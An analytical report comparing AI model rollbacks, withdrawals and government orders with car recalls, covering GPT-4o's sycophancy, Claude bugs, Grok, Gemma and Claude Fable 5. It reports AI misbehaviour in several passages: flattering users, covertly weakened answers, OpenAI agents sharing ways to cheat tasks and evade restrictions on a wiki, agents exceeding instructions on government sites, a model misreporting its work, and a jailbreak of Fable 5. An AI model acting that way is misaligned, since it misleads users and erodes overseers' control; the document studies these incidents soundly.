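Five months later, Waymo's cars were still entering construction zones. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned them from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three robotaxis had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said the incursions had recurred despite corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars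 collided on Highway 101.

Waymo's November failures may have had a different technical cause from those in June, but the danger to road workers is the same.

Waymo then stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The wider pause was legally voluntary, but it came within a week of an official finding that Waymo's cars were an imminent hazard. It was also the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The state's ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

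In 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis because they might drive onto flooded roads. Later that year, on 18 November, several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and blocked traffic, and the company suspended service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It paused rides in the Bay Area again from 23 November, this time before the forecast storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

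Waymo runs its own fleet, so it didn't have to persuade thousands of owners to install anything. The hard part was making software that handled the situation correctly. The pauses worked at once because they kept cars off the freeway, and so out of freeway construction zones, even if the software was still faulty. But they also meant fewer rides for Waymo, which gives a company a reason to try a patch first and restrict service only if the patch fails.

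Restrictions like these are easier to enforce on cars than on chatbots. An operator knows where its cars are, so it can reliably keep them off freeways. A developer that wants its chatbot to stop giving medical advice needs a filter that recognises medical questions, and the filter can fail too.

### Tesla's driver-assistance recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because its Autosteer feature, which keeps a car in its lane while a human supervises, didn't do enough to prevent misuse by inattentive drivers. Tesla sent out an update with more warnings and checks. The following April NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this was adequate, citing its own early tests and crashes in cars that already had the update. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

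The disagreement was partly about what the defect was. Tesla could fix a lack of warnings by adding some, but if the defect was that drivers stopped paying attention, the update worked only if it changed their behaviour, and the number of cars that had installed it didn't show whether it had.

Two months after the Autosteer recall, Tesla recalled 2,193,869 cars because the lettering on some warning lights was too small, according to NHTSA. That repair is much easier to check, since anyone can measure the letters. Most complaints about general-purpose AI models are closer to the Autosteer case. A developer can add a message telling users to consult a doctor, but it then has to find out whether people who need a doctor actually go.

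### Checking that a patch worked

It is hard to confirm that a patch has fixed a rare failure. Suppose a robotaxi wrongly enters one in every 10,000 construction zones it meets. Even if a patch does nothing, the company has a 90% chance of seeing no failures in the next 1,000 zones. It would need about 30,000 zones without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 1 in 10,000.

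The developer of a hosted model can run 30,000 test prompts far more easily than Waymo can find 30,000 construction zones, but the tests are informative only if they resemble what users will type. This is especially difficult with jailbreaks because, unlike floods and roadworks, people who want to get past the safeguards will adapt by looking for wording that the patch doesn't cover.

If a rollback would remove the defect, it is easier to trust than a patch, because the patched model is a new version, while the earlier one has already been in use and its faults are better known. If a rollback wouldn't help, it may be safer to restrict the model until there is enough evidence that the patch works.

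For hosted models, the completion rate is not very useful because it can reach 100% within hours whether or not the patch works. A regulator would learn more from the failure rate before and after the patch, ideally measured by someone other than the developer. Waymo's failures happened on public roads, where another driver filmed the robotaxi trying to pass the police. Failures of a chatbot patch usually occur in private conversations, so outsiders may not find out about them unless the developer gives them access to its data.

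## Cases in which developers rolled back or withdrew models themselves

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 is much better documented than most chatbot recalls, which leave behind only a few news stories. The company published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), a week after releasing the update. Later that year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

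### How a flattering update reached ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and adjusted its personality and helpfulness in five major updates over the following year. To make an update, the company first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

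The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear).

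For example, suppose the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one, and two signals score each answer from 0 to 1.

| | Main signal | User ratings | Total if weighted 90:10 | Total if weighted 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Training favours frankness with the first set of weights and flattery with the second, although the answers are the same in both cases and the ratings correctly record what users like.

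OpenAI's tests before launch mostly gave good results. A candidate that employees called HH stood out in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But these measures are poor at detecting flattery, because an overly agreeable model will tend to score well on them. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

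OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought HH felt off. OpenAI reports that these testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, part of the company had identified the problem before any ordinary customer saw the model.

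Managers released HH anyway because its numbers were good. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision, and Willison (2025) considers it the biggest mistake of the episode.

### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Users send OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, puzzling emails about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, and he asks staff to look into them |
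| Late March | OpenAI releases an update known internally as GG |
| Before 24 April | Some staff think the next update, HH, feels off |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases HH, and users immediately complain of flattery |
| 27 April | OpenAI concludes that HH isn't behaving as it should, and late that night changes the model's standing instructions |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts rolling back to GG |
| 29 April | Altman announces that the rollback is complete for free users |
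| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |
| August | OpenAI replaces GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which is less validating |

OpenAI started the rollback one day after 27 April, when the company says the problem became clear. That was three days after the first public complaints and at least four days after the testers' warning. Even the longest of these delays is very short by the standards of car recalls.

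OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions before rolling the model back because the edit was faster. It took one night and reduced much of the flattery, while replacing the model took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Paying customers waited longer than free ones for the rollback, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

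OpenAI then promised to change its launch process. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence came from proxy measures or testers' impressions. It would add sycophancy tests, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, give more weight to testing by hand, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before general release. It would also announce updates, even subtle ones, and list their known limitations.

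The promise to block launches matters most, because OpenAI already had the warning it needed. A new sycophancy test will catch another flattering model but probably not a different, unexpected defect. To catch one of those, the company would still have to act on testers' impressions when its preferred metrics look good.

### The defect that the rollback left in place

GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, nevertheless described GG as having "more balanced behavior". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to restore an earlier version because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG stayed the default model for hundreds of millions of people.

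This is the case O'Brien and colleagues warned about, in which a rollback doesn't go back far enough. The two versions make an unusually good comparison because the company, product and type of defect were the same. OpenAI lost little by replacing HH, since vocal users hated it and GG had most of the same skills, but replacing GG would have meant giving up abilities that customers valued. OpenAI replaced HH within days, while flattery remained a problem in GG until August, about four months after its release.

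A more innocent explanation is that GG was milder. Flattery that makes the product look ridiculous is easier to recognise than a friendly tone that harms a small number of people over weeks of conversation. OpenAI was also not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases can't be attributed to GG in particular, and some of the people might have become ill without a chatbot. But the cases suggest that the milder version of the defect was more serious, because it lasted longer and drew fewer complaints.

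The eventual repair seems to have made ChatGPT less appealing to some users, who found GPT-5 cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In the one-day rule for recalls, the profit from waiting another day, m, includes profit from the extra visits of people who like being flattered.

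### Faults in Claude that took weeks to find

Anthropic had nothing to gain from three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August 2025, but one of them still lasted a month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the dates:

| Fault | Went live | Models affected | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed on 4 September |
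| Stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Errors in selecting the next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and perhaps Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and on 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. The first bug initially affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose 2% of normal answers and half of faulty answers lead to a complaint. With 0.8% of answers faulty, the complaint rate would rise from 2% to about 2.4%, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the bug much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests, which would raise the complaint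 rate in this example to nearly 10%.

Anthropic's own tests didn't detect the problem either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the model had made errors. This is a real drawback of protecting users' privacy, because a developer whose staff could read every conversation would probably find such bugs sooner.

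One of the bugs surfaced when Anthropic removed an earlier workaround. The company had added it in December 2024 for an error that sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and removed it the following August because it thought it had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a compiler, the software that prepares the model's code for its chips.

Anthropic couldn't reproduce this fault on Sonnet 4, but it rolled back the change there as a precaution. Unlike many of the device managers in Ball, Shah and Donohue's experiment, it didn't wait until it understood the cause.

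The best-known part of the episode is a shorter failure of Opus 4.1, which lasted 56.5 hours, from the evening of 25 August to the early morning of 28 August. Anthropic attributed it to a new version of the software that runs the model, in a notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. The dates match those of the stray characters, so this was probably the same fault. Anthropic had already rolled back the change for Opus 4.1 when it posted the notice on 29 August, according to IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025).

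Customers also heard about the Sonnet 4 bug late. Anthropic posted a public notice in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September, five days after the fix and about a month after the first complaints. When Anthropic published its postmortem in mid-September, it was still rolling the fix out on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude. The bug affected very few requests on Bedrock, but the delay shows that even a hosted model can take weeks to repair everywhere if it runs on more than one company's platform.

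Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't reproduce the problem, either in tests or through its employees' own use of the tool. It eventually traced the complaints to several changes that affected different users at different times. It fixed one on 10 April. Another, an instruction to write less, took effect on 16 April and reduced code quality. Anthropic removed it four days later, then reset all subscribers' usage limits, a small form of compensation.

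### Recalls that followed a public outcry

Developers have acted much faster when a failure was obvious and embarrassing. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it began repeating racist abuse that users fed to it. Meta took down the public demo of Galactica in 2022 after the model generated plausible but false science.

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. xAI switched off the bot's replies there the same day. It later traced the posts to a change made the previous night to the code around the model. The change, which was live for about 16 hours, had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

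In late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's model Gemma had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Within about two days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could chat with it. This was only a restriction, because developers could still use Gemma through the API and anyone could still download its weights. Google argued that Gemma was a tool for developers and was never meant to answer consumers' factual questions. On that view, the problem was who was using the model, and removing it from the website was a reasonable remedy, even though the removal did not stop Gemma from inventing allegations.

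xAI was slower when Grok's image editor became a scandal. In late December 2025, users were asking it to undress women and children in photographs posted on X. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation through Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers, and several days later it said that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The first restriction kept the feature available to the customers who paid for it, so it cost xAI little revenue, but it also left those customers able to abuse it.

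Anthropic's fastest reversal concerned a limit it had imposed on purpose. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, openly passed some requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. When users asked about building advanced AI models, however, it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

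AI researchers found the paragraph within hours. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had apologised by the next day and decided to make the limits visible, but it did not remove them.

An awareness date makes little sense here, because Anthropic knew about the hidden limits from the start and didn't consider them a defect. On 9 June it learned that its customers did. The weakened answers might have gone unnoticed for months if Anthropic hadn't described them itself, because they affected only three requests in every 10,000 and showed no visible sign.

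### The cases compared

The table shows each delay in days from the first public warning. Where nobody recorded that date, it shows the days from the launch or the faulty change, which is the longest the delay could have been.

| Case | First warning | Action | Type | Days | Who raised the alarm | Substitute available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Launch day | 16 hours after launch | Withdrawal | Under 1 | Users | No |
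| Galactica, 2022 | Soon after launch | Third day | Withdrawal | Up to 3 | Scientists | No |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | 25 April | 28 April | Rollback, after a patch | 3 | Users, and some staff earlier | Yes |
| Grok's replies on X, 2025 | 8 July | 8 July | Withdrawal from X | Under 1 | Users | Not on X |
| Claude Sonnet 4 bug, 2025 | Early August | 4 September | Patch | About 30 | Users | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 25 August or later | 28 August | Rollback | Up to 2.4 | Unclear | Yes |
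| Gemma in AI Studio, 2025 | Late October | About two days later | Restriction | About 2 | A US senator | Yes, the API |
| Grok's image editing, 2025–26 | Late December | 9 January | Restriction | About 14 | Users and the press | Partly |
| Claude Code instruction, 2026 | 16 April or later | 20 April | Rollback | Up to 4 | Users | Yes |
| Fable 5's hidden limits, 2026 | 9 June | 10 June | Patch | 1 | AI researchers and developers | Yes |

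In eight of the ten cases, the developer acted within four days. Carmakers take 282 days on average, but the two figures aren't comparable because the car data include thousands of obscure defects that carmakers had to report by law, while the AI cases are mostly ones that became news.

The table also leaves out quiet fixes, which may be faster or slower than the announced ones, and defects that developers leave in place. GG, for example, isn't in the table because OpenAI never recalled it, and the public knows about its role mainly because employees talked to reporters. The average delay in the table is about six days. Adding GG as an eleventh case with a delay of 130 days, roughly the time from its release to GPT-5, would raise the average to about 17 days. A handful of similar cases would make AI developers look much slower, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there are.

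Outsiders also raised the alarm in nearly every case. This could be true whether developers are good or bad at finding their own mistakes. If they catch a fault before launch, there is nothing to recall, and if they catch it afterwards, they can often fix it without an announcement.

An incident from 2026 illustrates how misbehavior by AI agents can stay hidden from the public. In May, a swarm of OpenAI's agents turned DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers, into a message board where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around the company's restrictions. No automated monitoring caught this, The Next Web reports. Outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits and traced them to OpenAI, and Reuters published the story on 4 September. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but had said nothing publicly while they dealt with a separate incident, a cyberattack on the AI company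 Hugging Face.

### Models that developers held back

Some developers have recently found it easier to stop a model before release. OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it was worse at being honest about what it had or hadn't done and at asking for permission before going ahead with tasks. When it went ahead without permission, it sometimes used outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between a model that stays within its instructions and one that keeps going when a task gets difficult (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*).

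In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception, among other behaviours, as a reason to block a launch. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 is some evidence that it kept that promise at least once. The company let worrying behaviour outweigh good results, which it had not done with HH when that model did well on one measure.

The cancellation also cost OpenAI much less than a withdrawal would have, since it could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, launched weeks earlier. The publicity was fairly good too, and Pearl gave the company credit for not shipping a faulty product. Developers therefore have more reason to announce a cancellation than a patch, which may make them look more cautious than they are.

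OpenAI had earlier slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. It added safety testing after determining that the model's hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold, and at launch it limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Both measures had the same purpose as restrictions on a deployed model, but no customer lost access they already had.

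Companies have also paused training. OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It paused again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites that summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents had found developer keys for accessing Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Other agents had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

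OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A training pause doesn't change what customers are already using, so it isn't a recall. If a deployed model has the same fault as the one in training, the pause protects only users of the next version.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a broader pause on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company won't release new frontier models for general use until its filters against misuse improve, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its existing models stay on sale, so the pause doesn't break any customer's product, but it costs Anthropic future revenue, possibly a lot of it.

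These decisions fit the economic argument that developers will be more willing to hold back a model than to withdraw one. They don't prove it, because a company may also hold a model back because it is late, expensive to run or not much better than the last one.

### How the predictions hold up

The economic models predict that developers will roll back updates faster than they withdraw whole models. In the table, the withdrawals were at least as fast. Microsoft, Meta and xAI each acted within three days, while the rollbacks took two to four days. But the prediction depends on how much revenue a withdrawal would lose, and Tay, Galactica and Grok's replies on X can't have earned much. None of the three had thousands of businesses building on it, either.

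The lack of such a case could mean that developers won't withdraw a lucrative model, or that no lucrative model has yet had a defect that called for withdrawal. Anthropic took two of its most advanced models offline in June 2026, but on the orders of the US government. The related prediction, that withdrawals come later when more revenue is at stake, is also untested because there are no cases to test it on.

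OpenAI's choice of GG over an older version of GPT-4o is better evidence that value to customers matters. OpenAI could have gone back further with about the same technical effort, but chose not to because of what the model would lose. This is only one decision by one company, but the reason for it is unusually well documented.

Having a substitute made less difference than the theory implies. The longest delay in the table was for Sonnet 4, where Anthropic only had to send requests to the right servers, and some of the shortest were for products with no replacement. A substitute makes it easier to act, but the developer still has to know what to replace.

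The prediction with the most support is that developers act faster on visible defects than on hidden ones. Users saw HH's flattery immediately, and OpenAI reversed it in three days, while GG's subtler flattery lasted for months. Fable 5's hidden limits lasted one day after critics read about them. The Claude bug that affected 0.8% of requests lasted a month.

The theory explains the pattern by incentives, since a firm has no reason to wait when a visible defect is hurting it. The Claude bugs point to a simpler reason, that some defects are harder to diagnose. Anthropic was losing goodwill every day and gained nothing by waiting, so m was close to zero or even negative, but it still took a month because it couldn't find the cause. A long delay in another case therefore doesn't show that the developer had a motive to wait.

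The cases also can't show whether developers investigate more slowly when they fear what they will find. OpenAI's leaders received strange emails in March 2025, but the company was still not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress that spring. Perhaps it didn't want to find a problem with a version that was increasing use of ChatGPT. But it may not have understood the problem, and Anthropic investigated its bugs slowly even though it had no revenue to protect. Researchers would need internal records of how many people a company assigned to each investigation, and when, to distinguish between these explanations.

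As far as is known, no legal reporting deadline applied to any of the cases in the table, so they can't show whether developers would prolong an investigation to postpone such a deadline. There is slightly more evidence on the prediction that developers report less when a report will become public. OpenAI warned the federal agencies whose websites its agents had probed, but it didn't disclose the DseWiki incident until outsiders found it. OpenAI was already in the news for one rogue agent, so it had an obvious reason not to announce another. But it wasn't choosing between a public report and a confidential one, which is the choice the theory addresses.

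Fear of lawsuits should make developers prefer quiet patches to public recalls, but in May 2025 OpenAI published a long and candid account of its mistakes. It had not yet faced wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT. Adam Raine's parents filed the first that August, after their teenage son's suicide, and by November there were five. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's remaining sycophancy in a new product, GPT-5, without announcing a recall. Companies usually put their improvements into new models, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that lawyers had become more cautious. But a launch can include what is effectively a recall, and a researcher who counted only announced rollbacks would miss it.

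Finally, developers that are about to raise money should be slower to disclose defects. Goldman reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic had disclosed the model's hidden limits in its own documentation, and it apologised within a day of the criticism. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because Anthropic didn't regard the limits as a defect when it disclosed them, and it had little left to conceal once critics had found the paragraph describing them.

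## The government-ordered withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had switched both off for every customer because of an order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

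The hours in the table come mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources from both sides.

| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model |
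| 12 June, 1 pm | By an Anthropic source's account, the government gives the company 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrives, requiring a licence before any foreign national can use either model |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
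| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The letter only restricted access, but Anthropic withdrew the models because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order covered foreigners living in the US as well as those abroad. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That's possible, but Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties, and if Anthropic had kept the service open for Americans, it would have broken the rule whenever a foreign student in Boston logged in.

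The withdrawal took about a day from Amazon's call and less than five hours from the letter. NHTSA takes years on average just to open a car investigation. Officials could move this fast partly because they skipped most of the usual steps. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the letter had no interagency review and didn't need one. There was also no regular channel for the complaint. Amazon took it to the Treasury Secretary, who knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

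Lifting the order took 18 days. Anthropic can restore a hosted model about as easily as it can withdraw one, so most of that time must have gone to negotiation, testing and building a new filter.

### The dispute over the defect

David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI czar, gave the government's side in a post on X the day after the shutdown. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails", so anyone could use the underlying hacking abilities if the guardrails failed. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated such a failure, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei refused. Sacks added that Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a kind of cyberweapon and had a duty to patch any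 hole, "big or small".

According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks also wrote that the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the report seriously and moving to fix the problem or pause access.

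In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that Friday, Anthropic disputed that there was much to fix. It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The technique amounted to asking the model to review some code, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable, and thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, no frontier developer could release anything.

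Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic reported that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities in its own tests. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement hadn't mentioned this code, so the finding was somewhat more serious than customers could have known on 12 June. But every model Anthropic tested could write such code too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and these comparisons are strong evidence against calling the finding grave.

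The two sides also disagree about what officials asked for. Sacks described a request to fix a specific flaw. Anthropic's source described a call in which officials demanded a shutdown and gave no details of the threat. Both accounts could be right, since the two sides had already talked for hours that morning.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. Her view deserves some weight, although Anthropic was the one that showed her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

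The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly justified the order. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic, which had the most to lose, is still the source of the most detailed public account of the evidence.

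Officials gave other reasons as well. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The news site Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. These concerns are compatible but call for different remedies, since a better filter on Fable 5 wouldn't address a leak from a company that already had Mythos 5.

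### Acting before the facts are clear

If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything Amazon had demonstrated, whether the order was a mistake depends on the test a government applies. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two. Under an *incremental-risk* test, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do more than existing tools already allow. Under a *capability-based* test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify an order, even if other tools offer it too.

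The incremental test avoids pointless shutdowns, because removing one of several equivalent models barely hinders an attacker. But it requires up-to-date knowledge of every other model, which Hoefer doubts the agencies have. The capability test is easier to apply but could cover nearly every frontier model. The best argument for it is that nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

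There is another reason for haste. A demonstration shows only the least that a bypass can do. Amazon's researchers got a modest result, but officials hearing about it on Thursday night couldn't be sure that a more skilled person wouldn't get much more from the same technique. In simplified form, keeping the model offline for another day is worthwhile if

pH > C

where p is the chance that the bypass is serious, H is the expected daily harm if it is, and C is what a day without the model costs its users and developer. With invented values of 5% for p, $1 billion for H and $30 million for C, the expected harm is $50 million a day, and the shutdown is justified. If two days of testing turn up nothing worse and p falls to 0.5%, the expected harm is $5 million, and the model should go back into service.

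An emergency order is easiest to defend in its first days. The order against Anthropic had no end date, and officials never published what evidence would lead them to lift it. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked for that information in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested those models against the same standard.

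The economic models predict that a developer will resist withdrawing a lucrative model over a defect that few people can see. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a report that Amodei turned down requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. This is weak support for the theory, because a company that sincerely thought the finding trivial would also have refused.

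### Whether using a model is an export

Export law was an unusual way to order a withdrawal. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or "technology" (information needed to develop, produce or use something) abroad. The bureau normally does this by publishing a rule, but it can also send an *"is informed" letter* to privately notify one company that it now needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the bureau has used these letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never nearly this broadly.

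The order applied to people inside the US through the *deemed export* rule. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the US, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. A release to an Anthropic engineer with a Canadian passport and no green card therefore counted as an export to Canada.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries.

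The difficulty is identifying what crosses the border. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three candidates:

- The model's weights are the clearest example of controlled technology. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only staff, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem.
- The model's answers might count if they contain information needed to build or use something that export law controls, such as tools for a cyberattack.
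- Access to the running model is the broadest candidate and the hardest to fit into the law.

The case against treating access as an export is strong. A customer types a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown cites three opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) in which the bureau advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 the bureau excluded "theoretical or potential access" from what counts as a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the controls already covered it. A rule about the military intelligence services of particular countries is also a strange basis for cutting off civilians in countries such as Norway.

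The government's best argument is that access can give away much of what the weights contain. In *distillation*, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Rozenshtein's argument about answers also supports the government, because if a filter can't reliably stop dangerous answers, a ban on all foreign access is a crude way to prevent their export. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities.

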